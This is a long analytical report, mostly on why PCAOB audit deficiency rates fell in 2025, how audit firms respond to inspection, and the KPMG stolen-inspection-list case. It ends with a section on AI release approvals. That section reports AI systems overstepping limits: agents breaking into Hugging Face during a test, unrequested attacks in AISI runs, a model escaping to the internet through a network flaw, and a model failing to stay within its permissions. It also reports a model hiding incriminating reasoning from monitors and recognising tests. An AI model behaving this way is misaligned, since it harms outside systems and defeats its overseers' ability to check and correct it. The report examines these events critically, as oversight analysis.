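These odds hold only if findings in different audits are independent. One flaw in a firm's audit manual can cause findings in several audits, so the true odds are probably less extreme. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole fall, but the test can't distinguish better auditing from a higher threshold for findings or a change in the clients a firm audits.

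Kramer also argues that the improvement was suspiciously fast. Extending the trend from 2022 would have given a rate of 17% in 2025, and extending it from 2023 would have given 14%, compared with the actual 8%. These forecasts are imprecise because each is based on a few rates that vary by chance. The 14% forecast has a margin of about 12 percentage points either way, so 8% is well within it. The 17% forecast has a margin of about eight points, so 8% is just outside it. The evidence that the rate fell is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the fall sped up.

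The mix of risk-based and other inspection selections doesn't explain the fall either, because it was the same in both years at the six global network firms. PCAOB staff published their priorities for the 2025 inspections in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB staff outline 2025 inspection priorities*, before any of the changes in the board's leadership.

### Kramer's case for softer inspection

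Kramer set out his argument in September 2026, after a hostile year and a half for the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the Board's members, required the PCAOB to reduce its staff, and cut its 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026). In the announcement of the new Board, SEC chairman Paul Atkins promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors" (SEC, 2026).

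Other signals pointed the same way. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said in December 2025 that a fresh look at the inspection program could help "avoid unnecessary inspection findings". In July 2026 King & Spalding told audit firms that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings successfully. The law firm sells help with such challenges, and its memo came out a week after the date on the last Big Four report, too late to have prompted challenges to those reports. But the memo shows how the profession's lawyers read the new leadership.

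Kramer finds a more specific clue in the reports' dates. The Board dated all four of the previous year's Big Four reports February 26, 2025. This time it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. Kramer argues that if the new members had only needed time to learn the job, they would not have approved two reports in May and another nine weeks later. He also doubts that a few difficult technical questions caused the delays. He sees two remaining possibilities, that the Board removed findings at the firms' request or that the SEC overturned them. He thinks the first is more likely, because an SEC review would normally have left a redacted report on the PCAOB's website.

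The Board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, retired from EY in 2019 after 40 years there. His chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant also came from EY, whose rate fell most. Kramer asks whether all three stayed out of any decision on EY's report.

He concedes that his theory means "piling one speculation on top of another", but he finds it even more speculative to suppose that all four firms improved massively at once.

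The report dates are weak evidence that the Board intervened. If it had spent the extra weeks deleting findings, the delayed reports should show lower deficiency rates than the prompt ones. EY's delayed report showed a rate of 5%, but so did Deloitte's, which was among the first the Board approved.

### The firms' case for better audits

EY gives the most detailed account of how it improved. *EY's AuditClean Up* (Elam, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article dated October 1, 2025, reports that EY standardized its approach to audits, set up central teams to support its auditors and revised its training. Its $1 billion investment, planned through 2027, was partly for audit and tax software that uses AI and partly for higher pay for junior staff. PwC also said it was seeing "meaningful improvement."

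These accounts come from the firms themselves and describe what they spent and changed. They do not show that audits using the new software or the central teams had fewer findings than audits without them. A firm could use its internal inspections to make that comparison and publish the results.

EY also dropped clients, which an EY executive said was a deliberate step to speed up the firm's improvement. It had a net loss of 101 public company audits between January 2023 and June 2025, while Deloitte gained 61, KPMG 43 and PwC nine. If the departing clients were the hardest to audit, EY's deficiency rate would fall without any change in how it audits the rest. Investors in those companies would gain only if the next auditor did better. The deficiencies don't seem to have simply moved with the clients, since rates also fell at the other three firms and at smaller US firms.

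The four firms were all under the same pressure, which weakens Kramer's objection that they would not improve at the same time. The PCAOB had publicly criticized them for their results in 2022 and 2023. They were also preparing for QC 1000, the new standard on firms' quality control, which the SEC approved in September 2024 and was then due to take effect in December 2025. Most of the audit work inspected in 2025 was done during those preparations. In its *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026), which proposed changes to the standard, the PCAOB said it believed firms had already made many improvements to comply.

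### What the dates rule out

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April to August 2025 | Inspectors do most of the 2025 work at annually inspected firms |
| July 22, 2025 | Chair Erica Williams resigns, and Board member George Botic later becomes acting chair |
| September 25, 2025 | Botic announces lower preliminary rates at the six network firms |
| October 1, 2025 | EY expects a rate of 9% or less |
| January 2026 | The SEC cuts the PCAOB's budget and names the new Board |
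| February 2026 | Logothetis takes office |
| May 21 to July 22, 2026 | The dates on the Big Four reports |

The new Board took office after the 2025 inspections had finished, so it can't have made inspectors more lenient that year. It also didn't create the fall by editing reports, because the fall was already visible in September. *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) reports that Botic said then, with inspections still under way, that the PCAOB could say "with certainty" that it expected lower rates. Later events, such as the plan to close the PCAOB's Office of the Investor Advocate described in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026), are even less relevant to the 2025 results.

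EY forecast a rate of 9%, which means at most six deficient audits out of 64. The published report has three. So if the forecast reflected the findings EY then expected, later decisions removed at most three from the report. Even a fall from 18 to six would happen by chance only about once in 170 times.

The same reasoning makes it unlikely that many findings were deleted at the other three firms. If the Big Four's rate had been 14% before any intervention, about 36 audits would have had findings. With six at EY, the other three firms would have had 30 between them, almost as many as their 32 the year before. That doesn't fit PwC's report of meaningful improvement or Botic's announcement, unless Deloitte and KPMG had got worse. The Board or the SEC might still have removed a handful of findings. Adding five to the published total of 20 would have raised the rate from 8% to 10%.

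The timing leaves open the possibility that the inspectors themselves were more lenient. The House passed its bill while they were working, and Williams resigned before they had finished. She resigned at Atkins's request, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Staff who feared for their jobs, or expected new leaders to disown aggressive findings, may have dropped doubtful cases without being told to.

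PCAOB enforcement did change quickly. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 37 enforcement actions that year, 84% of them from before Williams resigned, or about 31 in the first seven months and six in the last five. This is only indirect evidence about inspection, because the Board's members decide whether to bring a disciplinary case, while staff inspectors make the first judgment about an audit file. King & Spalding noted in July 2026 that the inspection staff was still largely the same.

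Oversight has not softened everywhere. Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* reports that the SEC is setting up its own enforcement group for auditors. The chief enforcement accountant expects the group to pursue "fundamental failure" rather than second-guess auditors' judgments. If PCAOB inspectors moved toward the same distinction in 2025, they would have stopped citing auditors over whether testing 25 invoices was enough, but still cited those who tested nothing. That would fit the 2025 reports, in which most of the deficient audits at the six firms left something entirely untested. Sorting the 2024 findings the same way would show whether that share has risen.

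### What other firms' results add

Kramer suspects that regulators may have favored the largest and most politically influential firms. If so, the Big Four's rate should have fallen by more than the rates of less powerful firms. But Jha, writing after Kramer, reported that the rate for annually inspected US firms outside the six networks fell from 52% to 18%, or by about two-thirds, compared with three-fifths at the Big Four. Mergers and other changes in the group's membership may account for part of its fall, but there is no sign that regulators favored the Big Four.

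A higher threshold for citing deficiencies at every firm would explain why large and small US firms improved together, but not why the deficiency rate rose from 24% to 26% at the networks' members outside the United States. If the new threshold had cut their rate by three-fifths, the same proportion as at the Big Four, it would have been about 10%. If inspectors did raise the threshold, then either these members' audits got much worse in the same year or inspectors applied it mainly in the United States.

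The foreign members' results also weaken the firms' case. These members belong to the same networks as the US firms and probably share much of their software, so if technology had caused most of the improvement, some improvement should have shown up abroad. EY's central support teams and smaller client list fit the pattern better, because both were changes at the US firm.

Canada's results are a partial check on whether softer inspection explains the fall, because the SEC has no say over Canada's audit regulator, CPAB. CPAB's then chief executive credited the better results there to firms' attention to quality management. Most of Canada's improvement came in 2024, so it supports a real recovery from the bad results of 2023 but doesn't help explain the further fall in the United States in 2025.

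At the six network firms, the number of audits where the firm had to revise an opinion fell from four in 2024 to one in 2025. This points toward better audits, because a more lenient inspector would drop the arguable findings first and would find it hard to ignore an opinion that had turned out to be wrong. But with counts this small, the fall could easily be chance.

### PwC's fall in 2020

A single firm's rate has fallen this fast before. PwC's rate dropped from 30% in 2019 to 1.9% in 2020, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB 2021 inspection reports*. In 2021 it was 3.6%, or two audits out of 56.

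The precedent shows that a fall like EY's can happen without the upheaval of 2025. Softer inspection in general can't explain the earlier fall either, because KPMG should then have benefited too. KPMG's rate was still 26% in 2021, after four years of improvement, so it must have been higher in 2020.

PwC's rate then rose to 9% in 2022 and 18% in 2023. Either the improvement did not last or inspectors became stricter. The Big Four's combined rate also rose over that period. So even a real improvement at EY may not last. In 2025 all four firms' rates fell by at least a third, whereas in 2020 only one firm's rate fell sharply.

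### Which versions survive

The evidence rules out the new Board as the sole cause of the fall, and special treatment for the Big Four is unlikely to be the main cause. The evidence also makes it less likely that new technology transformed every firm in a single year.

A more modest version of the firms' case holds up well, in which the US firms improved their supervision under pressure from the 2022 and 2023 results, and EY also dropped clients. This explains why rates were already falling in 2024 and why smaller US firms improved too. Kramer's case still stands in a narrower form, in which PCAOB staff, working under threat, became less willing to press arguable findings during 2025, and the Board may have removed a few more in 2026. Both accounts can be true. Real improvement probably explains a substantial part of the fall, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

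The PCAOB doesn't claim to know why the rates fell. When its staff published the 2025 rates in October 2026, Logothetis said the staff were still working to identify the factors behind them.

The PCAOB could investigate the cause of the fall using its own records, by counting the comment forms per inspected audit in each year and the share that became findings. If inspectors wrote as many forms in 2025 as in 2024 but fewer became findings, the later stages of review had become softer. If they wrote fewer forms, either the audits were better or the inspectors were less demanding from the start. To tell which, one team could reread 50 Big Four files from each year and apply the same written threshold to all 100.

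### How the redesign will affect comparisons

The PCAOB plans to shift its inspections from individual audits to firms' quality control systems, which will make comparisons with later years harder. The change is based on QC 1000, which takes effect on December 15, 2026, and requires a firm to identify what could go wrong in its audits, adopt measures to prevent it, check that they work and evaluate the whole system every year. Logothetis argues that bad audits often result from poor training, thin staffing or weak supervision, so inspectors should examine those directly. In a speech that accompanied the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*, he said he hoped to begin a pilot in 2027 and use the new approach everywhere in 2028.

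The PCAOB loosened the standard before it took effect. Its September 2026 amendments no longer require the largest firms to have an outside person or group review their quality control. A firm that finds a deficiency in one audit has to look for similar ones elsewhere only if the deficiency left, or could have left, a conclusion wrong or without sufficient evidence. Firms may also choose the date of their annual evaluation. Investor groups had warned against using the one-year delay to rewrite the standard, while audit firms complained that its detailed rules raised costs without improving audits. Vien reports that the SEC approved the amendments on November 2.

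Slides that PCAOB staff prepared for an advisory council show what the new inspections might look like, though the Board has not approved the proposals (PCAOB, 2026). If it adopts them, three changes would make later deficiency rates no longer comparable with the current series.

Inspectors now review 64 audits at each Big Four firm. In the staff's illustration, they would review 10 to 25 at a lower-risk firm and 25 to 60 at a higher-risk one, plus some targeted picks. Two deficient audits out of 20 would give a rate of 10%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 30%. But the slides label the main group "random, traditional", and if most of it were random, the results would be more representative than they are today. Logothetis has also suggested that the PCAOB might inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), so the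 sample sizes are far from settled.

The Part I.A category would disappear. Its nearest replacement, "Audit Failure / Not Independent", would cover audits that lacked sufficient evidence and needed more work. It would also include cases where the auditor might not be independent, which today's deficiency rate excludes. Some current Part I.A findings would move down to "Improvement Required" because the rest of the evidence made a material error unlikely. The share of audits in the new category could therefore be higher or lower than the old rate even if neither auditors nor inspectors had changed.

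At present, a Part I.A finding stands even if the firm later does the missing work and confirms its opinion. Under the draft, inspectors could also treat a deficiency as less severe if that later work supports the opinion. That would blur the difference between an unsupported opinion and a wrong one, and an auditor who did too little work would get a better inspection result if the client's financial statements happened to be right.

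The PCAOB could keep its inspection results comparable over time by grading the same audits under both systems during the pilot. If 40 audits were deficient under the old definition and 28 were failures under the new one, readers would have a rough conversion rate for later years. Without that overlap, nobody will be able to tell whether the 8% rate of 2025 lasted.

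## How audit firms respond to being inspected

In studies with a fair comparison, inspection improved both the audits and the inspection results. Auditors whom the PCAOB can inspect give investors more warnings, and firms criticized for their ICFR work later report more material weaknesses. But auditors also put in less effort after a clean inspection. KPMG staff used a stolen list of upcoming inspections to correct the audits on it, and BF Borgers kept signing opinions for hundreds of companies despite years of poor inspection results.

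PCAOB staff linked the lower deficiency rates of 2024 to their own pressure on firms. The rates alone can't prove that, because a firm could lower its rate by improving only the work it expects inspectors to read. Researchers also can't compare inspected US firms with uninspected ones, since every US firm that audits public companies is subject to inspection, so they have had to look for other comparisons.

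### Auditors the PCAOB could not reach

The PCAOB must also inspect foreign firms that audit companies registered with the SEC, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared the auditors in those countries with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report material weaknesses in its controls. *Blind Spots*, an earlier version of the study, found no such difference before the PCAOB began its work. Lamoreaux found the benefit both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one.

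The lack of an earlier gap makes it more likely that inspection caused the later one, but governments that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways that began to matter at the same time. Warnings about a client's survival are a doubtful measure because Aobdia linked them to more Part I findings, so the extra material weaknesses are better evidence.

Lamoreaux studied the effect of being open to inspection, whether or not inspectors had come. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?*, examined the added effect of a first inspection. They studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but whose auditors had registered with the PCAOB. After the first inspection, the audits of these companies improved too. PCAOB inspectors don't review such audits, so an auditor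 who only wanted better inspection results had little reason to improve them. This improvement is some of the strongest evidence that firms do more than tidy the files inspectors will see.

### What happened when inspectors turned to controls

DeFond and Lennox's *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* compared US audit firms that had many ICFR findings with those that had few. Adverse ICFR opinions had fallen steeply, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses. In 2010, the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on ICFR audits.

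| Big Four firms | 2005 | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse ICFR opinions, all clients | 10.0% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Adverse ICFR opinions, clients with materially misstated accounts | 19.9% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Inspected audits with an ICFR deficiency | n/a | 4% | 33% |

The middle row supports the SEC's suspicion. It covers companies that later restated their accounts, which means their controls had failed. Auditors caught fewer and fewer of these failures at first, then began catching more after inspectors put pressure on audit firms.

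The study covers 13,933 ICFR opinions from 102 audit firms and tests whether a firm issued more adverse opinions after an inspection report with a higher rate of ICFR deficiencies. Because many things changed between 2010 and 2013, it doesn't rely on the trend over those years, and it accounts for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. The predicted chance that a client would get an adverse opinion was 2.0% when the firm's ICFR deficiency rate was about 3%, and 5.2% when the rate was about 39%.

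A nervous firm might simply hand out adverse opinions to please inspectors. DeFond and Lennox give several reasons to doubt this:

- Companies with misstated accounts also received more adverse opinions after critical reports, and the increase did not tilt toward companies without misstatements.
- Inspectors faulted how auditors had tested controls or judged the weaknesses they found. They never faulted a firm for failing to issue an adverse opinion, and firms that had issued more of them did no better in the next inspection.
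- Findings unrelated to controls had no measurable effect on ICFR opinions, so the response matched the criticism.
- Audit fees rose after critical reports, as they would if auditors did more work. The rise was statistically significant only at firms that the PCAOB inspects every year.

The study can't show what would have happened without inspections. Firms with few findings may have improved too, in which case the comparison understates the benefit. The improvement was also far from complete. Even in 2013, 91% of Big Four clients with materially misstated accounts had received a clean ICFR opinion.

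A higher deficiency rate in the table does not necessarily mean worse audits. The Big Four's ICFR deficiency rate rose more than eightfold because inspectors were looking harder, and their ICFR opinions became more accurate over the same years.

### Effort after a finding and after a clean result

Aobdia (2018), in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, followed individual audits after an inspection. If inspectors made a Part I finding, the firm put more effort into that client's later audits and into uninspected audits by the same office or partner. If inspectors made no finding, both the firm's effort and the quality of the client's financial reporting fell. Aobdia concludes that auditors and clients in several cases "gravitate toward the level set by the Part I Finding bar".

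Part of this pattern might arise without any response to inspection. For example, a team that gets a finding in a year when it is short of staff would put in more effort the next year anyway if it were fully staffed again. That explanation works less well for the partner's other audits, which were not selected because of a bad year. If inspection caused the fall in effort after a clean result, that is a real drawback of the program, because most inspected audits have no finding.

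Audit teams respond in much the same way to their firms' internal inspections. Aobdia and Petacchi found that teams that had worked harder in anticipation of an inspection returned to their earlier level of effort after a good rating. After a bad rating, they worked harder on the client's future audits.

*Insights into auditor public oversight boards* (Hanlon and Shroff, 2022) reports a survey of 170 inspectors in 20 countries, 27% of the inspection staff at the regulators concerned. A large majority of the inspectors believed that auditors often respond to inspections by changing their procedures and quality control. They described changes ranging from better documentation to the removal of partners. Some, however, thought auditors cared more about keeping fees low than about raising quality. Inspectors know better than most outsiders what happens after an inspection, but they were also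 judging the value of their own work.

Nobody has yet separated two reasons for working harder: avoiding a finding this year, and avoiding the closer scrutiny that follows one. Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, propose to do so with a model in which

r = q × π

Here r is the chance that inspectors report a deficiency, π is the chance that the deficiency exists, and q is the chance that inspectors detect and report it if it does. Suppose careful work lowers π from 40% to 20%. If q is 50%, r falls from 20% to 10%. If a bad record raises q to 75%, the same drop in π lowers r from 30% to 15%. Working carefully now therefore makes a firm less likely to have a reported deficiency this year and less likely to face the higher q next year.

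The paper is a proposal and has no results. Its model assumes that inspectors never report a deficiency that isn't there and that the PCAOB's policy stays fixed. The second assumption would be hard to defend for 2025.

### KPMG and the stolen inspection list

Pressure to improve inspection results can also lead a firm to cheat. In 2014, KPMG had the worst results of the Big Four, with findings in more than half of the audits inspectors reviewed. It began recruiting PCAOB staff and hired Palantir, a data analysis company, to help predict which audits inspectors would choose.

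One recruit, Brian Sweet, joined KPMG in 2015 and brought confidential PCAOB documents with him, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year. He shared the list with his new superiors. Another PCAOB inspector, Cynthia Holder, followed him to KPMG. In March 2016, her former colleague Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, passed her the confidential list for that year's inspections. She gave it to Sweet, who took it to senior partners.

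KPMG had already signed opinions on the listed audits, but many of the files were still open. Staff reviewed those audits again and revised workpapers so that inspectors would find fewer problems. In early 2017, Wada, who by then wanted a job at KPMG, leaked that year's list as well. A KPMG partner who heard about the leak reported it within the firm, which then told the PCAOB and the SEC. KPMG later dismissed the head of its audit practice and several others.

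Federal prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In March 2019, a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality at KPMG, of wire fraud. That June, KPMG agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty. The SEC's case also covered auditors who had shared answers to internal training exams, including some that tested what they had learned from earlier enforcement cases.

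The courts later threw out Middendorf's and Wada's convictions because of a ruling in an unrelated case. In December 2022, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Blaszczak* that a government agency's confidential plans for regulation were not "property" under the wire fraud law. Prosecutors accepted that the same reasoning undermined their case against the two men. The ruling concerned the scope of one criminal law, not the harm done by the leak, and KPMG's settlement with the SEC stood.

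The list of audits to be inspected was valuable because inspectors look at so few. Suppose 40% of a firm's audits are deficient and inspectors choose 50 audits to review. They should find about 20 deficient. If the firm knows which 50 they will choose and repairs half of the deficient ones, the deficiency rate among inspected audits falls to 20%, while the rate among the rest stays at 40%. Anyone who uses the published rate to judge the whole firm will then underestimate its deficiency rate by about half.

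Locking audit files sooner would have blocked only part of the scheme. Auditors of companies with a December year-end typically sign in February or early March, so in late March 2016 many KPMG files were still within the 45 days then allowed for completing them. Most would have been closed under the present 14-day limit. The PCAOB's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* lists reducing the opportunity for improper alteration as one reason for the change. But the 2017 list leaked before KPMG had signed many of the affected opinions. A team that learns of an inspection that early can do extra work on the selected audit without breaking any rule about closed files, and only keeping the list secret prevents this.

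The case also shows a risk when staff move between a regulator and the firms it inspects. Sweet and Holder took information with them, and Wada had a reason to please a possible employer. A ban on all such moves would make it harder for a regulator to hire the people it needs who have done audits. It would be less disruptive to let fewer people see the full list, record who opens it, and remove inspectors from a firm's inspections as soon as they discuss a job there. If a list leaks anyway, the regulator can draw a new one.

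### Why poor results did not stop BF Borgers

BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm, was one of the ten largest US auditors by number of public-company clients. On May 3, 2024, the SEC accused it of massive fraud and found that it had failed to follow PCAOB standards in audits and reviews behind more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. At least three-quarters of the filings that relied on its work in that period were affected. Staff had copied the previous year's workpapers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million. Both accepted a permanent ban from practicing before the SEC.

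The PCAOB inspected BF Borgers throughout the firm's growth, and every year by 2023. According to press reports in spring 2024, inspectors had found deficiencies in every audit they reviewed in the firm's latest two published inspections. The public therefore had a warning before the SEC acted, but it came late. During the usual lag between an audit and its inspection report, BF Borgers signed opinions on another year of accounts for the same clients.

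BF Borgers's 100% deficiency rate did not make it look unique. BDO, a much larger firm that nobody has accused of running sham audits, had deficiencies in 86% of its audits inspected in 2023. CFO Dive reports that in a single year inspectors found Part I.A flaws at 96% of the small firms on the three-year schedule that they were inspecting for the first time. A deficiency rate counts an audit with too small a sample of invoices the same way as an audit that nobody performed. An inspector who reads one file at a time may also miss copying, which would be much easier to spot by comparing each file with the previous year's, including the dates on which staff created the documents.

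The PCAOB can stop a firm from signing opinions only by suspending it or revoking its registration through a disciplinary case. Sarbanes-Oxley generally keeps such cases confidential until they end, and a firm that appeals to the SEC can usually delay the penalty. These rules protect firms from being ruined by an unproven charge, but they also let clients keep hiring a firm without knowing it is under investigation.

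Many clients may not have cared about audit quality. *Weak Incentives for Audit Quality*, a study of broker-dealers, suggests that clients with little demand for good auditing hire low-quality auditors, which then gain market share. BF Borgers's clients were mostly small companies that needed a signed audit opinion to meet their filing duties and may have had few investors who asked about the auditor. When the SEC banned the firm, those clients could no longer use its audit reports in new annual filings. They had to hire a new auditor, which also had to re-audit earlier years. A regulator that foresees this disruption might hesitate to act, but waiting increases the number of companies affected.

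### What gives a finding force

An inspection finding has little effect unless it has consequences for the audit firm or its partners. KPMG cared so much about its inspection results that its staff cheated, while BF Borgers carried on despite its own poor results.

DeFond and Lennox report that auditors told researchers a bad inspection hurts their pay and chances of promotion. Large firms can therefore use pay and promotion to make partners respond quickly. At a firm that one person owns and runs, such as BF Borgers, nobody inside the firm can penalize the owner this way. The PCAOB's threat to publish criticism of a firm's quality control after 12 months also works only if the firm has a reputation to lose.

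Publishing a finding hurts audit firms whose clients depend on investors. In separate research on foreign companies, Shroff compared what happened after the first inspections with what happened after the first inspection reports were published. Companies' financial reporting improved before publication, but Shroff found that borrowing and investment rose only afterwards, when outsiders could see the results. MIT Sloan reports that new capital rose by 0.5% of assets and investment by 0.3%, or $5 million and $3 million for a company with $1 billion in assets. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) found that investors responded more strongly to earnings news once public oversight of auditors began.

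A bad report can hurt the audit firm and its clients. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* found that, among audit firms inspected every three years, clients of deficient auditors sold new shares at a larger discount. The University of Kansas's *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) describes research by Nathan Lundstrom concluding that published findings also expose the audit firm to lawsuits. Amsterdam Business School's *Auditing the auditors* reports some evidence across countries that regulators improve audits more when they publish findings and have enforcement powers. Countries choose these policies for their own reasons, so the comparison can't show that another country would gain as much by copying them.

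Audit committees could give inspection findings more weight than they do. Doxey and colleagues asked 17 committee members to choose between pairs of hypothetical audit teams, and the accuracy of a team's past opinions explained more of their choices than its regulatory record. The sample is tiny. Committees can also seldom observe accuracy in practice, because most unsupported opinions never turn out to be wrong, though the preference would be sensible if they could. Aobdia's 2018 study suggests that some clients become more likely to change auditors after a finding about their own audit. Earlier research found little sign that US firms lose market share after a bad public report. Clients whose names came out during the KPMG trial were more likely to leave the firm, but its other clients were not.

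Penalties seem to deter firms beyond the one punished. In research that Liu and Matsuno summarize, offices of large firms improved their audits after the PCAOB took action against another office of the same firm, and small firms responded to action against local competitors. Baylor Business Review's *On Closer Inspection* says the research set out to test the complaint that the PCAOB was toothless. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* reports 27% fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024, which could weaken deterrence if it depends on visible cases. However, a larger share of the PCAOB's cases about audit work alleged failures of quality control (73%, up from 53%).

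### Defensive documentation

Suppose inspectors tell the pump-maker's auditor that 25 invoices were too few. The next year, the auditor could test 40, or test 25 again and write a four-page memo explaining why that was enough. The memo may protect the partner, but it gives investors no new information about revenue unless writing it exposes a gap in the reasoning. Audit firms complain that inspections produce many such memos.

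When the PCAOB proposed to make it easier to punish individuals for negligence, SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce (2024) warned that fear of being second-guessed makes auditors avoid risk and could harm audit quality. King & Spalding complains that rigid comments on individual audits distract from real threats to quality. Some theory supports the concern. *A Multi-Method Analysis of the PCAOB’s Relationship With the Audit Profession* (Ege, Knechel and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that regulators should try persuasion before penalties, because otherwise they may create a culture of resentment.

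Inspection does more than produce better files, because paperwork can't explain the main benefits that researchers have measured. A longer memo doesn't uncover a material weakness at a company whose accounts are wrong, and it doesn't improve the audit of a foreign company that PCAOB inspectors will never review. Firms surely do produce some defensive paperwork, and Hanlon and Shroff's inspectors list documentation among the things that change.

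The criticism of inspections is stronger when it is about cost. Audit fees rise after critical reports, and a higher fee can pay for more testing, more memos or both. DeFond and Lennox say they can't tell whether the benefits justify the extra cost. Audit firms could supply much of the missing evidence by using their time records to compare the hours teams spent gathering evidence with the hours they spent writing it up, before and after an inspection finding.

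## How AI deployment approvals are signed and checked today

AI developers approve their own releases under policies they wrote. Outside researchers test some models before release, and since 2025 a few have also reviewed a developer's written case that its models are safe. The PCAOB selects finished audits, checks whether the evidence was sufficient at signing, and publishes the share that fell short. Nobody appears to do this for AI approvals, so the share that lack sufficient evidence is unknown.

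### The approval of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on September 3, 2026, under its Preparedness Framework, which sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical, and lists safeguards for each. Two days earlier, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

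OpenAI may release a model rated Critical if it judges its safeguards strong enough, so the approval file has to show both that OpenAI measured the danger correctly and that the safeguards contain it.

OpenAI produced most of the evidence about Astra. Before staff could use the model internally, it had to pass an evaluation of its alignment, or whether it behaves as its developers intend. In its safety overview, OpenAI also reports offline tests and a program in which internal and external testers looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. OpenAI concludes that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

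Some of the evidence concerned a failure in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI tested the safeguards that its public products had at the time and believes they would have prevented the attack. That supports releasing a model with such safeguards, but it is weaker evidence about the safety of internal research, where the incident happened.

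The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra. It reported on September 28 that a pre-release version, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public gets the model with the filters on, so the result shows how much the approval depends on the safeguards, not that the release was a mistake. OpenAI ran or arranged most of the published tests of those safeguards.

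The alignment evidence also has a weakness. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI says Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models, can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, and often recognizes that it is in a test. Running more tests that the model can recognize won't show how it behaves in use.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive, or someone he names, decides. A board committee can review the decision. The framework does not require anyone outside the company to agree.

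At launch, OpenAI published a system card, a long report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The card is the nearest public equivalent to the approval file, but it is a summary for readers, and OpenAI has logged changes to it since the release. To judge whether the evidence supported the approval, an outsider would need that evidence as it stood when OpenAI made the decision.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, has since resigned. According to *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Robinson was the lead writer of the Astra card. Robinson says AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and calls for a change of culture. His resignation and criticism don't establish that the Astra approval was unsupported, but few people know better how OpenAI turned its evidence into a public argument.

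### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026. On September 28, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved it. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

The refusal is evidence that OpenAI's process can stop a release. But outsiders can't compare the evidence that led OpenAI to reject GPT-6.1 Astra with the evidence that led it to approve GPT-6 Astra, because an unreleased model has no launch report. Anyone who studies only published approvals will miss the refusals that show the developer's threshold for approval.

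On September 20, the same month as the tests, a research model in training used a flaw in network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and OpenAI accepts that they will slow its releases.

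### Anthropic's approvals lean on earlier ones

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, approves releases under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it rewrote in February 2026. It publishes a system card with each release and, every three to six months, a Risk Report assessing the danger from its models as a group. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary, describes how staff test the model, colleagues comment and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes a determination. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, for large advances in capability, the policy gives a veto to the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. He considers the policy more a plan than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at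 any time.

Anthropic supports some approvals by comparing the new model with an older one. It had already judged Claude Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new worrying traits. Anthropic reasons similarly about Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did worse than Claude Opus 5.5 on most of its tests.

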